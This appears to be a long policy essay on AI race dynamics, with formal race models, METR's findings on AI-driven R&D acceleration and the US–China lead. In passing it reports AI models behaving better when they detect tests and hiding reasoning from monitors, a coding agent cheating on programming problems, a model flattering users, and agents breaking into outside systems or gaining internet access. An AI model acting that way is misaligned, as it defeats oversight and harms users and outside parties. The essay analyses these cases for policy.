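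AI has since become a cause of the acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and thought that most of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's use of AI in research. It saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. The blogger thezvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

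Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also warned it could be overstating the speed-up. For example, the gains may not extend to messy work that is hard to grade. But forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress, measured by growth in effective compute, would speed up threefold by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. A doubling at one company 14 months later makes those figures look low, though it doesn't prove them wrong, because the measures differ.

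These findings weaken the simplest version of the hardware overhang argument. If algorithms drive most of the progress, idle chips would contribute less to a sudden jump in capabilities, and much of the progress would continue under a ban on large training runs. Ideas would accumulate during the ban unless it also covered the experiments researchers use to test them.

Another version of the argument still holds, and it may be more worrying. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Once AI can do that research, extra chips can run more AI researchers or experiments. If the first AI able to replace human researchers arrived when there were ten times as many chips, its takeoff could be much faster. Someone who expects this has a reason to want that AI to arrive while chips are relatively scarce, but at least as good a reason to want fewer chips.

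### Who gets to see the climb?

Building AI sooner is supposed to make its progress visible, so that society can react. This has partly worked. After AI agents caused several hacking incidents in 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called in September for a slower pace, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Warnings about capabilities nobody had seen yet would probably have achieved less.

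But the public learns about this acceleration late and in little detail. Much of the acceleration at Anthropic came from models it hadn't released. The company also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish explained, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, that publishing it could help others to go faster. This worry is reasonable, but it means that showing people why AI research is accelerating becomes more dangerous as the research speeds up.

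Oversight also takes the same amount of time however fast AI advances. METR's data covered mid-August to late October, and Anthropic finished training at least one new internal model during that time. If the pace of AI progress doubled, as much progress would happen during an 11-week investigation as previously happened in 22 weeks. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop in July 2025, identifies automated AI research as a possible source of "major strategic surprise", although the experts disagreed about how likely that was. If takeoff is short, a few extra weeks of it will hardly help institutions that need years to pass a law. The extra years before takeoff would help them more, provided that they used them.

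### Can capable AI do the safety research?

In 2023, OpenAI gave another reason for moving ahead, saying that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Researchers may need capable models to study, since some failures appear only in stronger systems, and they may also need them to help with the research.

Kaplan's data give some support to the hope that stronger models are easier to make safe. Among Anthropic's recent models, an automated misalignment score falls from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. But stronger models are also better at recognising tests, so part of the improvement could come from models behaving better when they detect a test. They can also do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

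Amodei believes that safety researchers who use current models as assistants get much more done than they could a few years earlier. Gan sees this as a reason for optimism but doesn't think it gives regulators a number they could rely on, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk.

Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. METR found such reports hard to interpret, and Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The 12-fold figure is also an average across different kinds of work, so it doesn't show how much safety research gained.

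AI also speeds up capability research, and may do so more easily than it speeds up safety research. METR found the acceleration on tasks with clear measures of success, and a model's honesty is harder to score than whether its code runs. At OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026), agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, and people still did nearly all the high-level planning. If safety research depends more on this human judgement than capability research does, faster AI could widen the gap between them. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that safety progress needed to increase relative to capability progress.

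The need for capable models in safety research is a reason to have them, but not necessarily to build the next one quickly. A company could train one, stop there, and spend a year using it for that research.

### What a month of delay buys

How much that year would be worth is the subject of Gan's model. During the 18 months of the scenario, a single laboratory divides its compute between serving customers, capability research and safety research, in shares of 45%, 50% and 5% at full speed. Its capability, F, rises from 0 to 1, and rises faster as compute grows and as better models speed up the research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S. The hazard rate per month is

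λ = [h(F) + k(F)·Ḟ]·e^(−S),

where h(F) is the state risk of running a model of capability F for a month, and k(F) is the transition risk per unit of capability gained. Adding 0.69 to S halves both.

The crucial unknown is how much knowledge a month of safety research produces. In Gan's main scenario, a month of research at the usual share removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan gets that figure by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would result in the same 40% risk that the forecasters expected under a system of outside assessors and risk caps.

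Gan then asks whether a regulator could promise both that the hazard will never exceed a ceiling of about 5% a month and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival can't overtake. Without any safety knowledge, the state risk of the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so the laboratory would have to halve it 5.8 times. Even with all its compute on safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as in the main scenario, the regulator couldn't keep both promises under any rule.

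If productivity is 0.69 or higher, at least one policy keeps them. Under this policy, the laboratory spends a year only on safety research, then repeats its original development path a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it, and almost all the rest can go to safety. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers get nothing for 30 months, which few companies would accept voluntarily.

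The value of one extra month of delay, in cumulative risk avoided, is

m·A − w,

where m is the knowledge gained in that month, A is the cumulative risk still ahead and w is the risk of running the current model for the month. At the start this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It turns negative around month 16. By then the current model is dangerous to keep running, and there is little risk left ahead for new knowledge to reduce.

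It might seem that a pause should wait until AI is capable enough to help with safety. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause that moves the compute for capability research into safety, starting at different times:

| Productivity of safety research at the end, relative to the start | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once (points) | Fall in risk from the best start (points) |
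|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | All | 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Triple | All | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Same | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Triple | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

Starting the pause later helps noticeably only if capable models make safety research more productive and much of the early knowledge also goes out of date. Even then, the delay adds about three points, while the pause adds more than 40. So someone can believe that capable AI greatly helps safety researchers and still want a long pause, perhaps starting a bit later.

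These calculations assume the laboratory doesn't use its extra chips to catch up after the pause. Gan also works out what happens if it does, in the pessimistic case where safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to cumulative risk while the laboratory waits, but rushing through the later, more dangerous levels subtracts 0.201. Because of this overhang, the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk. A permanent limit on capability research also raises it, by 5.4 points in Gan's example, because the laboratory spends longer at every level.

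The favourable result for the early pause depends on the assumption that a step taken twice as fast is no more dangerous, which people who worry about overhangs would reject. Gan acknowledges that catching up could add risk if the danger grew more than in proportion to speed.

### When the overhang argument holds

The argument holds only if chips and ideas accumulate at nearly the same rate whether or not AI advances. This is plausible for a short halt in AI development, because factories already under construction would still open. It is less plausible for a long one, because companies without better AI to sell would have less money for chips and less reason to buy them. Gan's model leaves out this effect because compute in it grows at a fixed rate whatever the laboratory does.

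The overhang argument also assumes that a jump is dangerous because it is fast. Suppose the yearly risk from new discoveries rises with the square of the speed of progress. Ten units of progress at one unit a year then add ten units of risk. Five idle years followed by five years at double speed add twenty, which is why an overhang is alarming. But five years at double speed with no halt beforehand also add twenty, so this concern supports a steady pace rather than acceleration in general. If the yearly risk is instead proportional to speed, all three paths add ten, and avoiding the jump does not reduce the risk.

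The overhang argument also depends on developers being unable or unwilling to restart slowly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) give an example of a slowdown that cuts capability research from 66% of a company's compute to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. Few chips would sit idle, but if the limit ended overnight, the company could more than triple its research compute. On Gan's square-root assumption, research would speed up by about 80%. Raising the limit a few percentage points at a time would avoid most of that jump, but it would require a regulator or an agreement between companies strong enough to last until the limit was fully lifted. The overhang argument is most convincing when a slowdown collapses halfway.

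The argument has also weakened with time. In 2023 one could think that speeding up would give up early time, when safety work was less useful, in return for more time later, when it would be more useful. If AI is now responsible for most of the acceleration in AI research at a leading company, as METR believes, that later period has probably begun. A developer who speeds up now would then be shortening the period that an early start was meant to lengthen.

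## Do races make developers less careful?

Extra time makes AI safer only if developers use it for safety work, and a developer with a rival close behind may feel unable to. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have built several models of this pressure, and in most of them competition makes developers less careful. But the models make different assumptions, which largely determine whether merging the developers would help.

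### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in *AI and Society* in 2016) sets out a simple model that later researchers have built on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

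A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams have *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how capable either of them is. Both start at total safety, so each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises to about 51%, a relative gain of 2%. Its chance of success if it wins falls from 100% to 99%, a loss of 1%. Cutting safety therefore raises its overall chance of winning and succeeding, and the other team has the same incentive.

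They keep cutting until both are at 0.5. Another one-point cut would still raise a team's chance of winning by 2%, but it would now also take 2% off its chance of avoiding a disaster, so neither team gains by cutting further. The winner then has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, and neither team is more likely to win than it was at the start.

The general formula comes from the same comparison. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the cut gains the team *se*ε/*µ*. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut costs it ε. Setting the gain equal to the expected cost gives

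s = µ/(en),

or total safety if this comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). A high *µ* means that capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping. When *µ* is close to zero, risk-taking decides everything and the teams take no precautions at all.

### Rivals, enmity and information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

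| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take big risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

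In the model, less enmity always means less risk. When nobody knows any team's capability, the risk depends only on enmity (*e*) multiplied by the number of teams (*n*), so halving the enmity lowers the risk as much as halving the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

Surprisingly, the model finds that the risk is lowest when teams know least about where they stand in the race. Suppose everyone can see that the leading team is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety level is *s*, overtaking is worth at most *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e* without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, so a team that knows the race is close takes hardly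 any precautions. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80%.

This result is fragile because it depends on Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that the smallest advantage guarantees victory, as Emery, Park and Trager (2022) point out in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In a real race, luck and unpredictable research bets also matter. When Emery and colleagues add that uncertainty, public knowledge is often safer than private knowledge, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less hard. Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If a loser's AI can cause a disaster too, the risk rises, partly because each team relies on the others to be careful. The original model is therefore a poor reason to keep AI progress secret, but a close race is dangerous in both versions.

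### More firms, less safety

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers choose a level of safety directly, but actual companies have to decide where to put money, chips and people. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the conditional risk, which is the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe once somebody builds it.

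If more firms share a fixed pool of industry resources, they put more of it into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

There is also a critical market size above which firms expect AGI to leave them worse off but race anyway; below it, they expect to gain from achieving AGI. Invented numbers show how racing at an expected loss can be rational. Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, with a loss of 20 for every firm, and is otherwise worth 10 to the winner. Even a firm that is certain to win has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. But if a rival is going to build AGI regardless, a firm that stays out expects −8, while a firm that joins and wins half the time expects −5. Dziuda gave the same explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work: a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part,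 so it may as well try to win.

The critical size also determines whether extra resources help. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, it can also lower the conditional risk, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but in a crowded market it raises that risk. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, whereas others would only tax or restrict computing power.

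This is a rare formal result in which AI comes sooner and is also safer. The improvement comes from the additional spending on safety, not from speed, and a government could increase that spending by requiring it of firms.

A convincing promise by one firm to go slowly can also help, because its rivals then have less to fear and slow down as well. A public project that puts safety before speed could have a similar effect on private competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say only that such policies improve welfare in some environments.

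### What this means for a centralised project

Both models support the idea that developers would be more careful if there were fewer of them. That is a point in favour of merging developers, but it is far from enough to justify a single American project.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the only drawback of precautions is that they set a team back in the race. The model's assumptions therefore make a monopoly perfectly safe, because a team with no rivals would take every precaution. A real monopoly could still be overconfident, face a political deadline or not know which precautions work. How well a single government project would handle these problems depends on its design.

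An American merger would also leave China in the race. Suppose there are two American teams and one Chinese team, with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, and nobody knows any team's capability. The chance of disaster is 33%. If the American teams merge and nothing else changes, it falls to zero. But if China sees the merger as a bid for supremacy and enmity rises to 1, the chance is 50%. The merger lowers the risk only if enmity stays below 0.75. These numbers are invented, and the model is crude because it assumes the same enmity between every pair of teams, but the example illustrates how a merger can affect risk by changing enmity as well as the number of competitors.

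The public project in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model is also quite different from a centralised project, because it competes alongside private firms and helps by being cautious. A government that took over the leading companies to beat China would lose that benefit. Neither model covers what the winner does with its power. If a dictator built AI that worked exactly as intended, that would count as a success in Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

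### Would fear of catastrophe stop the race?

Researchers disagree about whether everyone would slow down if AGI looked dangerous enough. They disagree because they make different assumptions about what each competitor expects its rivals to do.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models two countries. Each chooses either a baseline approach or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a benefit *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other has a chance *x* of being first, where *x* is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

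When its rival is careful, a country that accelerates gains

(0.5 − x)(A − B)

in expected prize and loses *c*. With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.2, the gain is 24. If *c* is below 24, both countries accelerate even though both would prefer mutual restraint, which is the prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is above 24, restraint is stable, provided each country trusts the other to hold back as well.

But if the rival accelerates, the country bears *c* whether or not it accelerates too. Accelerating then gains it 24 with no added loss, even if *c* is a million. Mutual acceleration is therefore always a possible outcome, however great the danger.

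That depends on one reckless country creating as much risk as two, an assumption Abraham and colleagues say they would like to vary. Suppose instead that one accelerating country causes 60 units of harm and two cause 100. Accelerating against a racing rival would still gain a country 24 units, but it would now add 40 units of harm, so the country would do better to hold back.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, starts from a race already under way, and concludes that the size of the catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. Let *V* be the value of AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, *D* the damage if it goes wrong and *π* the chance that it is safe. If the winner takes everything, the two sides get

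Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected damage is the same whether a country leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Leading is better whenever *πV* exceeds *I*. But the leader does better than it would with no deployment at all only if *πV* exceeds *I* + (1 − *π*)*D*. Between these two thresholds, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", a country deploys AGI even though it expects to lose by it.

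With *π* = 0.8, *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, a country deploys if AGI is worth more than 1.25, but the leader doesn't break even unless AGI is worth 26.25. If *D* rises to 1,000, the break-even value rises to 251.25 and the deployment threshold stays at 1.25. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first survives, so it is less willing to strike when war would be more destructive.

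The two models agree more than Tan's conclusion suggests. In both, a country that expects its rival to race should race too. Tan gets the bleaker result by treating the rival's acceleration as a given, while Abraham and colleagues ask whether both countries might hold back. Mutual restraint, which Tan's comparison leaves out, would lower the risk even on Tan's own assumptions. In Tan's model, the chance of safe AGI after *τ* years of research is *π* = 1 − e^(−λτ), where *λ* is the rate of learning. If *λ* is 0.2 a year, waiting from year 8 to year 12 cuts the chance of ruin from 20% to 9%, but neither country can get this benefit unless the other waits too.

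Tan's model also explains why people who fear AI might race hardest. If a country believes it has an 80% chance of making AGI safe and its rival only 70%, being first is worth an extra *D* × (0.8 − 0.7). With *D* = 100 that is 10, far more than the deployment cost of 1, so the country would deploy even an AGI that was otherwise worthless to it. Tan calls this the saviour premium, and cites Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as having justified racing in roughly this way. The reasoning is sound for whoever is the safest, if a rival is about to deploy. But at most one of the three can be the safest, and believing it gives each of them a reason to hurry.

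Tan calculates what a planner who counted both sides' losses would do. In the example, this planner would wait until AGI was worth 51.25. An American government project wouldn't be that planner, because it would still be one of the two competitors, so it might not avoid the suicide region even if it cared about the whole population.

Tan's remedies would change the payoffs. One is to make developers post collateral that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate. To remove the suicide region completely, the collateral would have to be twice the damage of a global catastrophe, which Tan concedes is impossible. Another is to share the prize, but with the numbers above, the loser would have to receive about 49% of it. A treaty that generous seems unlikely, although a smaller share would still help a little.

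Abraham and colleagues think restraint requires that each country can check on the other. Tan agrees that monitoring would calm a race early on, when it can show that a rival is years away. Near the end, it could have the opposite effect, because a country that sees it is about to lose might deploy an unsafe system first.

Bringing AGI closer can itself make restraint harder. In a repeated version of their game, Abraham and colleagues let AGI arrive in any round with a fixed probability, and give countries some return on ordinary AI progress until then. When *c* = 14, a country that accelerates against a careful rival gains a net 10 if AGI arrives in that round. If the chance of arrival is 10% a round, care is worthwhile only if it brings about 1.1 more in ordinary returns than accelerating would. If the chance is 50%, it must bring 10 more. The effect reverses when *c* is above 24, because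 both countries then have more to lose as AGI approaches.

In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but that each does best by sabotaging the other. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse in Root's model, as do powerful new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds existential and other systemic risks that build up over time. Fear of catastrophe might then restrain the race after all, which suggests that Tan's result depends on one particular set-up.

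### How developers have behaved

Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that companies were already cutting corners in 2025. Around 2023, they sometimes held back a finished model for many months. In 2025, their own reports typically described outside testing that lasted a few days to a few weeks.

Better safety procedures could explain part of the change, as Brundage acknowledges. But if they explained all of it, companies should have been fixing more of the known or easily discovered problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and there were reports of Anthropic's Claude Code cheating on programming problems. These cases are reasonable but not conclusive evidence, because models had also become more capable and had more ways to go wrong, and no one can observe how the same companies would have behaved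 without rivals.

There is a similar gap in security. RAND researchers judged that the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state hackers, while the companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. A theft would also make the race closer, which is dangerous in both versions of the race model.

The companies' policies are more direct evidence. Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say they may relax their safeguards if others do. This resembles the process Armstrong and colleagues describe, in which each team lowers its safety a little in response to the others. A company might never use such a clause, but including it shows that the company expects competition to affect its standards.

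Anthropic went further in February 2026. Since 2023 it had promised to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't keep them safe. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company replaced this promise with nonbinding public goals. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, Anthropic would no longer halt a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one.

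Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* reports that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. This argument is very close to Tan's saviour premium.

Competition may not have been the only cause. Anthropic also blamed Washington's lack of interest in AI safety. That same week, the Defense Department was threatening to cancel a $200 million contract unless the company dropped some of its limits on military use, although Mint's *Guardrails off for Anthropic* cites a source who said the two matters were unrelated. A company could also withdraw a promise without behaving less safely. Stronger evidence would be a model that Anthropic trained under the new policy but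 would have paused under the old one.

The company did refuse to relax two of the limits, those on AI-controlled weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The government was pressing it to do so, so replacing commercial rivalry with state control wouldn't necessarily remove the pressure to loosen safeguards.

### Can competition reward safety?

Anthropic originally hoped its policy would encourage other companies to adopt similar ones and then compete to have better safeguards, in a "race to the top". By 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks, but these included clauses that let the companies relax their safeguards. Duffy and Eadicicco write that Anthropic now suggests the race to the top hasn't happened.

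This failure is weaker evidence about binding commitments. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a promise slows rivals down only if they believe it, and a company can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes. The model could also explain why the heads of leading companies backed a slower pace in September 2026 while continuing to race. As Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris, a firm may support industry-wide rules because they relieve the pressure to give up safety to keep up with rivals.

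Competition can also make firms too cautious. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) consider two firms that can either release a possibly unsafe AI now or test it privately and release it later. If one releases first, the other learns from what happens. When private testing is unreliable and the two systems are similar, a firm may prefer to let its rival take the risk, and both may wait longer than would maximise their joint profit.

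As the danger rises in this model, the firms first release too early, then too late, and finally reach a point where neither releases early and competition makes no difference. Danger deters the firms here but not in Tan's model, partly because each is liable for some of the harm its own product causes, so the cost doesn't fall equally on leader and follower and doesn't cancel out. Choi and colleagues also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm. That fits the version of GPT-4o that flattered users quite well, but not an AI that has escaped human control. Even when failures are recoverable, a large advantage from being first brings back the race to the bottom.

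The forum essay *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* starts with a simple two-player model in which developers race to cut safety, then removes the model's unrealistic assumptions. A developer then benefits from cutting safety only if the proportional gain in its chance of winning, multiplied by how much worse a rival's victory would be, exceeds the proportional loss of safety. In the two-team example, a one-point cut from total safety raises a team's chance of winning by 2%. If the rival's success were 60% as good as the team's own (*e* = 0.4), that gain would be worth only 0.8%, less than the 1% loss of safety, so both teams would stay at total safety while still competing. Telling a developer that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe therefore removes one of its main reasons to be careful.

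Customers can also reward safety, but mainly when they can see it. They notice if a chatbot flatters them or writes fake code, and can switch to another company, but they can't see how a company uses models it hasn't released. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that AI companies have often lacked safeguards for internal use. If a company's most capable models are doing its AI research, some of the most dangerous uses of AI have no customers who could leave over poor safety.

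## Would a larger American lead be used to make AI safer?

If developers take less care when a rival is close behind, a developer that is far ahead should be able to afford more. It could stop at a dangerous point, fix the problem and still finish first. This is a large part of why some people who take existential risk seriously want the United States to hurry. Aschenbrenner made the case in 2024 in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. Written out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

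1. Someone will build superintelligence soon, whatever the United States does.
2. A careful democratic state is the safest candidate to build it.
3. A country with a long lead can pause at the most dangerous point and still finish first.
4. Going faster now makes the lead longer.
5. The leading country will spend its lead on safety.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei agrees with much of this but not with going faster. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow how fast they improve their models, and that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. He also urges democracies to keep their lead over China "as large as possible", mainly by holding China back. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he asks policymakers to deny China advanced chips, crack down on smuggling and stop unauthorised distillation,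 which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

### What a lead is worth

Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead, meaning that China now has the AI that American companies had a year ago, and that both normally advance at the same speed. The Americans reach a dangerous level and pause for six months to work on safety. How much of the lead survives depends on what China does in the meantime:

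| China's response to the pause | China's progress, in months at its old speed | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 6 | 6 months |
| Works 50% faster | 9 | 3 months |
| Works twice as fast | 12 | None |
| Steals the leading model at the start, then carries on | 18 | China leads by 6 months |
| Slows by half, for lack of new American models to copy | 3 | 9 months |

Speeding up beforehand would give the United States more time at the end, but only by taking the same amount from the beginning. Suppose the United States is 24 months of work from the dangerous level and China is 36. At normal speed, the Americans arrive in month 24 and have 12 months to spare. If they go 20% faster and China's pace doesn't change, they arrive in month 20 and have 16 months to spare.

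If China copies half of the extra progress, it arrives in month 34, and the Americans have given up four early months to gain only two late ones. Slowing China by 20% works better. China would then need 45 months, while the Americans would still arrive in month 24, giving them a 21-month lead without losing any early time.

### How large is the lead?

Most estimates from 2026 put the American lead over China at three to nine months. In May, American government testers judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind and said the gap was widening, but an independent index showed it holding steady, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) claimed that the lead had vanished by July because the Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3. In September, Mozilla, a nonprofit that campaigns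 for open models, put the gap between open and closed models at about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

The United States still appears to lead China in AI, despite reports that its lead had vanished. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best Chinese model scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap could widen to nine months, because Washington has made it harder for Chinese firms to rent chips abroad and American companies have made their models harder to distill. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from an average gap of seven months and adds two because American companies keep their best models to themselves for longer before release.

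Even a nine-month lead is shorter than the 12-month lead in the example. A six-month pause would use up most of a nine-month lead, and all of the lead if the lower estimates are right.

These figures may measure the wrong gap, though. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) from a forward-looking one (how long the follower will take to reach where the leader is now). Most published estimates are backward-looking, but a leader deciding how long to pause needs the forward-looking gap. If American companies made their last seven months of progress at twice China's speed, China would need 14 months to make the same progress on its own.

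But Chinese companies also rely on distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. This should give them a lead of about 13 months, but distillation cuts it by about 6.5 months. Anthropic found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The company says that new defences have since cut the data taken by 90–99%, but it doesn't expect them to work permanently. Beijing calls such accusations groundless.

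Copying shortens the American lead, but it also makes an American pause less risky, because a country that relies on copying slows down when there is less to copy. The Hindustan Times article compares China to a water-skier, who can catch up with the boat for a moment but never overtake it. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling outside models, partly because copying would make it hard ever to get ahead. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. I expect the slowdown in China would be delayed, since Chinese firms would first copy what American companies had already released.

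Theft is a greater threat, because it could give China unreleased models. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and that only level 5 would keep out a determined major state. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight. A few months spent on security might therefore add more to the usable lead than a few months of faster research.

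Parrack thinks the lasting American advantage is computing power, which he puts at about nine to one between the two countries. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. It could match the Chinese company's research computing with less than a third of its own and use the rest for customers, security and safety. This requires export controls to keep working, but American companies wouldn't have to run at full speed. Milder safety measures would hardly affect the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would cost 1–2%, against a tenfold advantage in computing power.

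### Do leaders slow down when they are ahead?

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. In August, it stopped training its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks after its agents had broken into outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. Parrack also mentions a cancelled release.

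The pauses show that a frontier company can stop when something has visibly gone wrong, but they are weaker evidence that a company will stop because its lead gives it time to. Together they lasted about four weeks, which is shorter than even the lowest estimate of the lead over China. OpenAI also wasn't clearly the leader. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the race and beating OpenAI "at its own game".

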